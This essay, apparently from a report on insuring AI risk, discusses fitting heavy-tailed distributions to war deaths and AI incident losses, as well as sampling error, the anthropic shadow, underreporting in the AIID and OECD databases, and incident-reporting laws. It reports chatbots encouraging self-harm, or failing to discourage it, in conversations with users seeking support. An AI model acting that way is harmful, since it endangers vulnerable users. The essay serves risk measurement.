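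Vasco took the number of combatants killed in each year from 1816 to 2014, as a share of world population, and kept the deadliest tenth of the years, which left about 20 data points. Vasco then used software to fit 111 types of distribution to the logarithms of these shares. Assuming that combatants are half of those killed, the worst year on record killed 0.3% of humanity, so extinction would take a death toll more than 300 times larger, relative to population. Vasco ranked the distributions by fit, and the median extinction probability among the best 100 was 6.36 × 10^(−14) a year, or about once in 15 trillion years. The power law gave 0.0122% a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. The fitted generalized Pareto distribution gave zero because its upper bound fell short of extinction.

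Aaron Clauset, first author on the paper that set out the power-law procedure, read a draft and objected to how Vasco judged fit. The software compared each curve with a histogram by least squares, and with 20 data points the histogram had only four or five bars. By this standard 102 of the distributions explained at least 99.7% of the variance, although their extinction probabilities ranged from zero to more than 1% a year. Clauset said such calculations "are fun, but they are not science", and recommended first testing which distributions are statistically plausible and then combining those. He also warned that even when a sample comes from a true power law, its curve often seems to bend downward at the largest events by chance.

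Vasco granted that the estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but still considered a downward bend some evidence of a thinner tail. Vasco also argued that the tail has to fall off eventually because the population is finite. However, we can't tell from that limit where between 0.3% and 100% of the population the fall begins.

Ryan Greenblatt objected to using the median, arguing that if several models are about equally credible and the data cannot distinguish between them, the right summary is close to their mean. For the same 100 distributions, the mean is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median. Vasco agreed in theory, since the models are mutually exclusive, but considered the median better in practice because one extreme model can dominate a mean. Greenblatt's argument is stronger. The probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under the competing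 models, weighted by how credible each model is. The weights need not be equal, and the 111 curves in a software library are not all equally credible as theories of war. But even a 1% weight on the power law implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in a million a year, about 20 million times Vasco's estimate.

Clare accepted that his own figure was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, but found an estimate of one extinction in 15 trillion years implausible in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. He argued that new weapons and globalization had changed the distribution of war sizes. Vasco answered that war deaths as a share of population show no clear trend over 600 years, and that Clare's figure required at least a 14.8% chance of extinction in any war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year. Vasco considered that chance far too high, while Clare thought it was high, "though perhaps not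 ludicrously".

Another commenter asked whether the same method, applied to deaths from cars and factory machinery, would prove that AI cannot cause extinction. Vasco agreed that it would not, because car accidents lack the features that could make advanced AI dangerous, but argued that past wars are a much better guide to future wars than car accidents are to advanced AI. The method therefore depends on first judging that the past events are of the same kind as the feared one.

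In 2024 Vasco repeated the exercise with conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* The median was zero, but the two main curves had switched order, with the power law now giving zero and the generalized Pareto distribution giving 0.035% a year. Vasco concluded that the results varied too much between distributions and gave more weight to power laws fitted to ever smaller groups of the deadliest years. The fit to the 32 deadliest years gave 9 × 10^(−12) a year. One problem with this estimate is that it comes from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Another is that the deadliest years fall in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 points may describe a single war.

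### Dragon kings

All these curves assume that the largest events come from the same process as the smaller ones. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that this is often false because, in many systems, an additional mechanism occasionally amplifies an event far beyond what the fitted tail predicts. He calls such events dragon kings. According to *Dragon-kings* (2012), "king" refers to monarchs whose wealth far exceeds what the power law for their subjects would predict. Sornette and his colleagues dropped the earlier term "outlier" because statisticians often discard outliers as errors.

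In one of his simpler examples, French city sizes follow a power law except for Paris, which is several times too large. He attributes this to centuries of centralized government. In another, small cracks in a composite material under stress release energies that follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest of them.

Sornette's main example is the stock market. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years, yet markets have had several crashes of that size in recent decades. Sornette argues that in a crash each fall helps to cause the next. He therefore studies drawdowns, the total losses from a peak to the following low. A single curve fits about 99% of them, and a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that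 the rest follow the same curve. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) estimates that extreme drawdowns happen 10 to 100 times as often as that curve predicts.

The best evidence for a separate mechanism is an experiment on rats, because the researchers could switch the mechanism on. They gave the rats a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the excitatory links between nerve cells. Seizure energies followed a power law in nine rats on a low dose, while the distribution for 19 rats on the highest tolerable dose also had a cluster of large seizures around a typical size.

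Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, showed how easily a poor fit can make extreme events look like dragon kings. Their test fits a curve to the largest 10% of events, leaving out the top 1%, and then checks whether the very largest lie further from the curve than chance would allow. When they fitted Sornette's type of curve to all 1,543 Nasdaq drawdowns between 1971 and 2000, almost all of the largest tenth deviated from it, but none did when they fitted it only to the upper part. They concluded that the original curve had too thin a tail. Similarly, among American catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004, Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center all lay within the range expected from a power law with a tail index of 0.97.

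But the test still identified some dragon kings. In New South Wales, Australia, electricity prices at nearly all daytime hours included jumps too large for the fitted power law. A plausible explanation is that electricity is hard to store and some buyers routinely bid the highest price allowed. Janczura and Weron accept that such deviations exist, but say it is controversial whether dragon kings are easier to predict than other extremes, as Sornette claims. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the existence of dragon kings among earthquakes as still debated.

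Vasco's second analysis sets dragon kings aside because the unobserved part of a tail could be either steeper or flatter than the fitted curve, with neither more likely. These possibilities do not cancel out, because a steeper tail can lower a fitted probability of 1 in a billion by at most 1 in a billion, while a second process could raise it to 1 in 1,000.

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) points out that the theorems of extreme value theory do not apply when a separate process adds events to the extreme tail, and recommends including such a process at least as one scenario among several. For an insurer of AI systems, an obvious scenario is a faulty update to a widely used model. Records of customers' separate losses would not include such an event before it happened, so the insurer would have to estimate its size from the number of customers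 who depend on that model.

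## Errors caused by a short record

A short record would cause errors even if databases missed no incidents and AI stopped changing. Assuming both makes these errors easier to see, because they can then come only from having too few incidents.

Suppose a company has recorded 200 independent losses from a power law with α = 1.2 and a minimum of 1, which could stand for $10,000. The probability that a loss exceeds x is x^(−1.2), and the true mean is α/(α − 1), or 6. On average, one loss in a record of n exceeds n^(1/α), so the typical largest of 200 losses is about 83. Losses above a size m account for a share m^(1−α) of the true mean. Losses above 83 therefore account for 41% of it, and a record of this length often contains none of them.

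In 37% of records of 200 losses, no loss exceeds 83, and the sample average is typically around 3.5. Across all records, the sample average has a median of about 4.2 and falls below the true mean of 6 about five times in six. An insurer that added a 25% margin to 4.2 would charge about 5.3 per incident and lose money in the long run. The remaining sixth of records overstate the mean, sometimes many times over, usually because they contain a huge loss. These errors would cancel out over many records, but the insurer has only one.

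| Losses recorded | Typical largest loss | Share of the true mean beyond it | Median sample average (true mean 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83 | 41% | 4.2 |
| 12,800 | 2,600 | 21% | 5.1 |
| 819,200 | 85,000 | 10% | 5.6 |

Each row has 64 times as many losses as the one above it, which only halves the missing share and the typical shortfall.

### The margin of error on the tail index

The tail index α is easier to estimate than the mean. For losses above a threshold, the logarithm of the loss divided by the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, and the Hill estimator averages k of these logarithms. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so the average has a relative error of 1/√k. The estimate of α has roughly the same relative error, so its standard error is about α/√k.

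If the company knew that the power law held down to 1, it could use all 200 losses, but in real data small losses usually follow some other curve. If it uses only the largest 50, the standard error is 1.2/√50, or 0.17, and an estimate of 1.2 has a 95% interval from about 0.87 to 1.53. The mean is infinite at the lower end of this interval but finite at the upper end. About 1 in 400 of the losses above the threshold are more than 1,000 times as large as the threshold if α is 0.87, compared with only about 1 in 40,000 if α is 1.53. To have an 80% chance of excluding an infinite mean, the company would need about 260 losses above the threshold.

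The margin is even wider when an analyst fits a GPD, because there is a second parameter to estimate. The standard error of ξ is then about (1 + ξ)/√k. With the same 50 losses, the interval for ξ runs from about 0.33 to 1.34, or an α between 0.75 and 3.1.

These formulas allow only for chance and assume that the curve and the threshold are right. Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 historical epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, and estimated an α of 0.62 for death tolls above 200,000. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) fitted a power law to the 43 of these epidemics that killed at least about 33,000 people, and obtained an α of 0.34 with a standard error of only 0.05. A lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, also fitted all 72 epidemics well. Cirillo and Taleb had checked whether the largest death toll's share of the total shrinks toward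 zero as data accumulate, as it does when the mean is finite. But when Corral drew samples of 72 from the lognormal, the share shrank so slowly that he could not distinguish the samples from the real epidemics.

### How slowly averages settle

When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the error of an average of n observations shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) concludes that forecasting such averages is usually hopeless and, as a cautious rule, treats any variable with an α of 2.5 or less as "not forecastable in practice". Cirillo repeats the rule in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, and warns that even a very large sample of banks' operational losses can be anecdotal.

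For the "80/20" power law, with an α of about 1.13, an average needs a few million observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. This is because averaging 30 normal observations divides the error of a single observation by √30, or about 5.5, while at this α the error shrinks only as n^(−0.115). A few million is far more than the 54,386 incidents in RiskNet, which cover AI harms of every kind. Taleb and colleagues give a figure of 10^14, which is much too high. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, gives more than a billion for nearly the same α, using an approximation that does not follow from his own definition of the error.

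In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) had criticized an earlier essay in which Taleb made a similar case. They called his attack on single-number forecasts a strawman, because serious modelers work with a distribution of outcomes. They also asked how extreme an event society should prepare for, and at what cost, since a distribution without an upper limit has no single worst case. In their view, extreme forecasts are reasonable early in an epidemic, but people should abandon them once better data make them implausible.

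Taleb and colleagues replied that a distribution built from past observations lacks the rarest events, which matter most. They recommend estimating the tail index and extrapolating from it. Four times as much data halves the error in the tail index, which is an advantage over the mean. But the company with 50 large losses still cannot tell whether its mean loss is finite, so estimating the tail index does not remove the problem.

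Knowing that losses have a ceiling does not remove the error caused by a short record. Corral (2024) compared several ways of limiting an epidemic's death toll to the world population in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, all with an α of 0.62. Cirillo and Taleb's method gave an average of 26.5 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. A power law that stops at the population limit gave 18.3 million, and one that fades out gradually gave 12.5 million. The first two curves are almost identical up to about a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. The chance that the sample includes an epidemic in the range where the gradual version differs is about 5%. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless, because the result depends more on the chosen curve than on the data.

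The probability that a loss exceeds a given level is much easier to estimate from 200 losses. In the company's example, 6.3% of losses exceed 10, and the share in a sample of 200 would usually be within two percentage points of that. Taleb and colleagues accept that such probabilities are easier to forecast, but object that they are of little use for managing risk because they omit how far a loss goes beyond the level. The objection is right for an insurer that pays the full loss. But if a contract caps each payout at 10, the insurer can ignore how far a loss exceeds 10, and a short record is much more useful.

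### Incidents with a common cause

All these calculations assume that the losses are independent. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of business deployments of AI depend on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A defect in one model can therefore cause losses at many companies. An insurer can group claims that clearly come from one event, as with the oil company's claims described earlier. But incidents months apart can also come from the same weakness in a model, and the connection may go unnoticed.

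Statisticians measure the lost information with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. If n incidents fall into equal groups of m, and any two incidents in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size of an average is

n_eff = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For heavy-tailed losses, ρ should be the correlation between the logarithms of the losses, because the losses themselves may have infinite variance. The Hill estimator also averages logarithms, so the formula applies directly to the tail index.

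Suppose that the 200 incidents come from 20 software faults, with ten incidents each and a correlation of 0.5 between incidents from the same fault. The effective sample size is 200/5.5, or about 36. If the 50 largest losses came from five of these faults, they would provide about as much information as nine independent losses, and the 95% interval for α would widen from 0.87–1.53 to about 0.4–2.0. The wider interval is still only approximate because there are so few faults.

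A larger record does not help much if the number of models stays the same. If incidents divide equally among three models, the effective sample size approaches 3/ρ as the record grows, where ρ is the correlation between incidents involving the same model. With a correlation of 0.1, a million incidents provide no more information than 30 independent ones. This limit applies to predictions about a new model, which may have different weaknesses. We could still learn a great deal about the three existing models from a million incidents, as long as the models and their uses stayed the same.

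### What the absence of a large event shows

A record with no large events still limits how common they can be. If a large event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. If the rate were higher, a record of n incidents would contain at least one large event more than 95% of the time. For a company with 200 independent incidents and no loss above $10 million, the limit is about 1.5% of incidents. The company would need about 3 million incidents without such a loss to establish a limit of 1 in a million.

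At the limit of 3/n, another n trials would produce three large events on average, and at least one with a probability of 95%. With ten times as many trials, the expected number would be 30. So a year without a catastrophe does not rule out, at the usual 95% standard, a very high chance of one next year. Someone who considered every value of p equally likely before seeing the record would put the chance of at least one event in the next n trials at about one half. A much lower estimate requires a reason other than the record to expect a low rate.

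The trials also have to be independent and comparable. If the 200 incidents carry only as much information as 36 independent ones, the limit rises from 1.5% to about 8%. A billion harmless conversations with a chatbot are little evidence about the risk from an AI agent that controls part of a power grid, because the chatbot had no opportunity to cause a blackout.

### The anthropic shadow

Any record people can read contains zero catastrophes of the kind that leave no survivors. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. They focus mainly on natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If a 100-kilometer asteroid had hit Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. They call the part of history in which such events can't be observed the anthropic shadow.

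In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some past period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories that leave survivors, the share containing a catastrophe is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, catastrophes appear in 1/11 of survivors' histories, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from that share. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events certain to cause extinction. Evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival, such as telescope surveys of asteroids, largely avoids the problem.

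The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors of a dangerous history will tend to find few catastrophes in their past. But long survival is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose that survivors look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which they had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. If P is 1/2, the chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 1 in 720, compared with 39% if P is 1/11. Survival alone favors the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely under the higher rate. Together, these favor the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The factor of 5.5 reflects only the comparison among survivors, so Thomas calls its use a form of base-rate neglect, though he finds it hard to determine the exact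 position of Ćirković and colleagues.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and who would exist whether or not humans survived. The Martian can treat the absence of fatal eruptions as ordinary evidence that such eruptions are rare. He argues that a human who knows the same facts should reach the same estimate, because knowing whether one is the human or the Martian gives no information about volcanoes. In an online discussion, *against anthropic shadow*, a commenter makes a similar point about Russian roulette. Players who survive can still conclude that they probably picked the safer gun, even though they could not have observed the other outcome.

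The argument depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers dispute. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay, applies the two main theories to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people reason as if they were a random observer from the world that exists. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to worlds with more observers. In the essay's example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and both possibilities start out equally likely. Survivors are 90 times as likely to exist under the lower risk, and both theories give final odds of 90 to 1 in its favor.

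Alexey Turchin accepts the anthropic shadow but thinks its effect on how long Earth should stay habitable is "not very large". He worries more that small human actions could trigger a natural catastrophe that is long overdue, such as runaway global warming. If survival is ordinary evidence of safety, this worry loses much of its support.

Thomas's argument is more convincing, and it means that the 3/n rule applies to extinction too. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which gives an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 on a constant annual risk of extinction. But that limit covers only hazards present throughout those years, which excludes advanced AI. For the four years since ChatGPT's launch, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53% a year.

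## Underreporting: which AI incidents are recorded and how the gaps distort the tail

The margins of error for a short record are calculated as if the record were complete. No record of AI harm is close to complete, and the missing incidents are not a random sample. How the gaps distort the tail depends mainly on whether large harms are more or less likely to be recorded than small ones.

### The records in late 2026

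Most counts of AI incidents come from two collections of news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors group them into incidents. On 25 October 2026, the database's highest incident number was 1783. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions.

The larger collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and it listed about 18,100 entries in early October 2026. Many are hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. Earlier that year, Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,312 hazards among 14,530 entries. *Whose Risks Count?* combines both collections with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and counts 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

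The MIT AI Incident Tracker has no incidents of its own. MIT takes those in the AIID and has language models rate their severity.

Incident counts can vary greatly by source. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them and the AIID only 47.

News reports often leave out the monetary size of a loss. Lawsuits and insurance claims usually include a figure, but it may not match the actual loss. Plaintiffs may demand a different amount from what they lost, and the final sum may stay secret if they settle privately. Insurers pay only up to the policy limit, so a $50 million loss under a $10 million policy looks like a $10 million loss unless the insurer also records the full amount.

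### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database:

- Detection: somebody has to notice the harm. Slow and diffuse harms often fail here. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one refusal, so the pattern can go unnoticed.
- Attribution: somebody has to recognize that an AI system played a part. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning and other sensitive records, which investigators may need to establish a cause.
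- Recording: somebody has to write the harm down, and the record has to survive. Regulators investigate fatal crashes of self-driving cars, but in many unregulated fields no institution keeps such files.
- Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. Companies have reasons to stay silent, governments suppress some terrorism-related incidents, and failed attacks rarely come to light. In *Whose Risks Count?*, fewer than 2% of incidents came from the company that provided or used the AI system.
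- Capture: a database has to pick up the report. Reports in languages other than English are less likely to get this far.
- Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Both databases look for separate events, so a harm that builds up over years may not qualify.

Which incidents get recorded can depend on where a single editor chooses to look. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around the country's election prompted him to search its local news and work backward. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

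Companies also disclose some types of harm more often than others. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed for investors. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Harms of this second kind can spread across a whole society and could be among the largest.

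If the six filters are independent, the chances of passing each one multiply, so a moderate advantage at each filter becomes a very large one overall. An incident with a 50% chance at each filter has a 1.6% chance of passing all six. A more dramatic incident with a 90% chance at each filter has a 53% chance of passing all six, which is 34 times as high.

### Twelve entries for up to 110,025 harms

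The number of harms behind a database entry is not always clear. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users who were seeking support. They found two matching entries in the AIID for 2024, each about one person's suicide. The 12 entries they found for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

Six of those 12 entries described individual cases, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three were composites, meaning reports about a general pattern. Two of the composites made up nearly the whole total. One reported OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the team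 removed composites and duplicates.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the true number for 2025 was about 4 million conversations. They start from OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and assume that other chatbots have similar users and give bad answers equally often. The estimate is rough, and it counts a bad conversation as a harm whether or not it led to an injury. Still, even 110,025 is less than 3% of 4 million.

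Entries that combine several incidents can distort a tail more than missing incidents do. No single event in the 12 entries harmed thousands of people, but an analyst who treated each entry as one incident would find two enormous incidents and several of size one, and would infer an extremely heavy tail. The same problem affects dollar losses. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) is a single entry that covers more than $600 million in thefts, including breaches at three separate cryptocurrency services.

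### If larger harms are more likely to be reported

Suppose that losses follow a power law, so that their density is proportional to x^(−(α+1)), and let r(x) be the probability that a loss of size x reaches the record. The density of the recorded losses is then proportional to

r(x)·x^(−(α+1)).

If r is the same for losses of every size, it affects only the number of recorded losses. A database that misses 98% of incidents at random understates their frequency by a factor of 50, but the proportions of small and large losses stay the same on average, and so does α. The smaller sample makes the margin of error on α about seven times as wide. Missing a whole country also lowers the recorded frequency without changing α on average, provided that losses there have the same distribution as elsewhere.

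If the probability r that a loss of size x is recorded grows in proportion to x^β, the density of recorded losses is proportional to x^(−(α−β+1)). This is a power law with a tail index of α − β instead of the true α, so the tail looks heavier than it is. The growth stops when r reaches 1. Above that size, every loss is recorded and the tail index is α again.

In an invented example, AI systems cause a million losses above $10,000, and the true tail index is 1.5. A $10,000 loss has a 1% chance of being recorded. With β = 0.5, the chance rises to 10% for a $1 million loss and 100% for losses of $100 million or more.

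| Losses above | True number | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |
| $100,000 | 32,000 | 1,500 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 150 |
| $10 million | 32 | 15 |
| $100 million | 1 | 1 |

Each tenfold increase in loss size divides the true number of losses by about 32 but the recorded number by only about ten. An analyst who had only the record would estimate a tail index of about 1 and conclude that the mean loss is infinite, when it is $30,000. Although the record omits losses at almost every size, extending the curve fitted to it overestimates the number of losses larger than any recorded. The curve predicts 0.015 losses above $10 billion, 15 times the true figure of 0.001.

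A larger record would not correct this error. With 15,000 recorded losses, the standard error of the tail index is only about 0.008, so the analyst would be very confident in the wrong value. Raising the threshold to $100 million would remove the bias but leave a single loss to fit. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of 50 observations for a power-law fit, and getting 50 losses above $100 million would require about 50 million losses above $10,000.

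Duplicate records can also make the tail look heavier. The OECD monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so it may treat a follow-up article published weeks later as a new incident. Large incidents probably attract more follow-up articles and therefore more duplicates. If the number of copies grows as a power of the loss, duplication lowers the observed tail index in the same way as β. However, the distortion from selective reporting stops growing once the reporting probability reaches 100%, while the number of copies has no such limit.

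### If large losses stay secret

The bias reverses if companies conceal their largest losses or settle them privately. Suppose the true tail index is 1 and every $1 million loss becomes public, but only a tenth of $100 million losses do. If the chance of publicity is proportional to loss size raised to the power β, then β is −0.5 and the observed tail index is 1.5. Only about 1 in 32,000 recorded losses above $1 million would then exceed $1 billion, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all losses above $1 million.

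Concealment is harder to correct for than a preference for reporting large harms, because raising the threshold makes the bias from concealment worse. Concealment probably has a limit, however, since a company can settle a $20 million dispute quietly but can hardly hide a loss that bankrupts it or an accident that kills hundreds of people. The chance of publicity could therefore rise with size, fall in the range where private settlement is practical, and rise again for disasters.

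Both news databases overrepresent acute and dramatic events, so their tails probably look too heavy over most of the range. Losses between companies are a likely exception, since both sides may prefer not to disclose them.

### Who decides that a loss involved AI

Whether an incident is attributed to AI can determine the largest loss in the record. In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an employee downloaded a tampered tool. In September a second employee downloaded malicious code after an interview for a job that did not exist. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two developers' systems, and they stole the cryptocurrency nine days later.

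The AI tool was one of several steps in the theft, and it is unclear whether the theft would have failed without it. The OECD's definition of an incident includes harms that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", and the AIID's requires only that a system is "implicated". The theft, as Binance describes it, appears to meet both definitions. A stricter rule requiring AI to be the main cause would probably exclude it. An editor who reads only the headlines could also miss the AI tool. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, both mention the tool, but their headlines, like that of The Korea Times, mention the job interview and not the tool.

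Suppose an analyst has 50 AI losses above $1 million, with an estimated tail index of 1. Adding the Binance theft lowers the estimate to 0.87, raises the size that 1 in 10,000 of these losses exceeds from $10 billion to about $40 billion, and adds more than $100 million to the average loss. Counting only the $3.45 billion left after Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets would change the estimated tail index by less than 0.01. Whether to include the theft matters far more than which figure to use, but no statistical test can decide whether to include it. The analyst can only state a rule for inclusion in advance and publish the results with and without the theft.

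Whether a theft is attributed to AI also likely depends on its size. A $6.3 billion theft leads to a detailed investigation that can reveal that the thieves used an AI tool, while a $50,000 theft by the same method might be recorded as ordinary hacking. This would make β positive even if every theft became known.

Insurance claims data can also miss AI losses. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a press release from the insurer Allianz Commercial, describes AI-related claims worth millions of euros and cases that could cost the industry about $100 million in total. Businesses ranked AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's 2026 survey, yet AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data. Allianz attributes part of this gap to the way losses are classified, since insurers may file AI losses under cyber, product liability, crime or directors' liability insurance. *AI Losses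 Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) adds that most insurers are not yet set up to track such claims and that employees often use AI tools without approval, which makes the tools' role hard to trace.

Hidden losses probably explain some of the gap, but people can also worry about harms that have not yet happened, and Allianz has a commercial interest in persuading clients that their exposure is larger than it looks. Some of its examples would also inflate a record of AI harm, such as lawsuits by shareholders who say that executives misled them about AI. Shareholders can bring these suits even if no AI system malfunctioned.

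A single failure can also lead to claims under several policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM with four scenarios: payment fraud with a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. Each involves different types of insurance. If a $30 million loss is recorded as three separate $10 million claims, the largest recorded loss is too small. Large losses probably split into more parts than small ones, which makes the tail look lighter. If every loss split into the same number of equal parts, the tail index α would not change.

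### Why severity scores cannot replace dollar amounts

The severity ratings in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* can't replace missing dollar figures in estimating a tail index. The tracker rates almost every kind of harm on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). But a tail index measures how quickly incidents become rarer as losses grow by a given factor, and the ratings don't show how many times larger losses are at one level than at another.

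Suppose 100 incidents have a rating of at least 4, and ten of them have a 5. The tail index is 2 if a rating of 5 starts at about three times the loss where 4 starts, 1 if it starts at ten times that loss, and 0.5 if it starts at 100 times. The ratings alone therefore can't determine the tail index. The top category also has no upper limit, so the worst incident on record and one a thousand times worse would both get a 5.

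Analysts could still estimate a tail index from categories if each began at a known dollar amount and raters applied these thresholds accurately. MIT has moved toward this by adding measurable criteria to its scale. But its raters are language models, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledges that they sometimes invent details and that their scores can cluster in one part of the scale. Human raters can be inconsistent too. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the AIID's own curators often gave the same incident different ratings.

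Vei and colleagues adapted the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, into an index for comparing harms without dollar values. The Gini coefficient comes from the Lorenz curve, which shows what share of all income goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. Drawing that curve requires adding up incomes, but severity ratings can't be meaningfully added. Vei and colleagues instead plot the rank of each rating, divided by the number of ratings M, against the share of incidents at or below that rating. Their index is the area under this curve. A higher value means that more incidents have high ratings.

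The area equals (R − ½)/M, where R is the average rank. The index is therefore an average rating on a different scale. It avoids dollar values, but it still gives the step from 1 to 2 the same weight as the step from 4 to 5, an assumption Vei and colleagues intended to avoid.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* extends this approach to MIT's separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. It uses Lorenz zonoids, which generalize the Lorenz curve to several variables, and related Gini indices to measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five positive ratings. Environmental harm ranks first on this measure, and the paper suggests that the top-ranked categories may deserve closer attention.

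The paper warns that a high index value does not show greater severity. One of the two indices reaches about 0.462 when all incidents have the same rating, whether high or low, and environmental harm scores 0.461. Environmental harm ranks first because nearly every incident in the database did negligible environmental damage, which makes its average rating almost exactly 1. Neither method estimates the chance of a harm worse than those on record.

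### New duties to report

Mandatory reporting could provide better data than news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues compare three laws that require it. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over an AI system. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents or encouraged voluntary ones.

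A requirement to report every loss above a fixed size is close to ideal for estimating a tail. In the invented example above, suppose a new law brings every loss above $1 million into the record. The number of recorded losses above that threshold rises from 150 to 1,000, which is enough to estimate the true tail index of 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.05.

The same law would make AI look more dangerous. The number of recorded losses above $1 million would rise almost sevenfold in a year, and their share of all recorded losses would rise from 1% to about 6%, even though only reporting had changed. An analyst who combined data from before and after the law, or fitted a curve across the $1 million limit, could mistake this jump for a heavier tail.

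Neither the EU law nor the two state laws require authorities to publish incident reports, and the EU has no single body that must collect them all. The EU law's definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Reports under the two state laws would come from so few companies that even full access to them might reveal only a handful of large losses.

Rising incident counts can mislead even when no new law changes what gets reported. Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that the potential for harm had become clearer and that reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) had grown by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But the OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more harmful, because the first depends partly on how many reports the database's editors collect and the second partly on how much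 journalists write about AI in general.

### Corrections and what they assume

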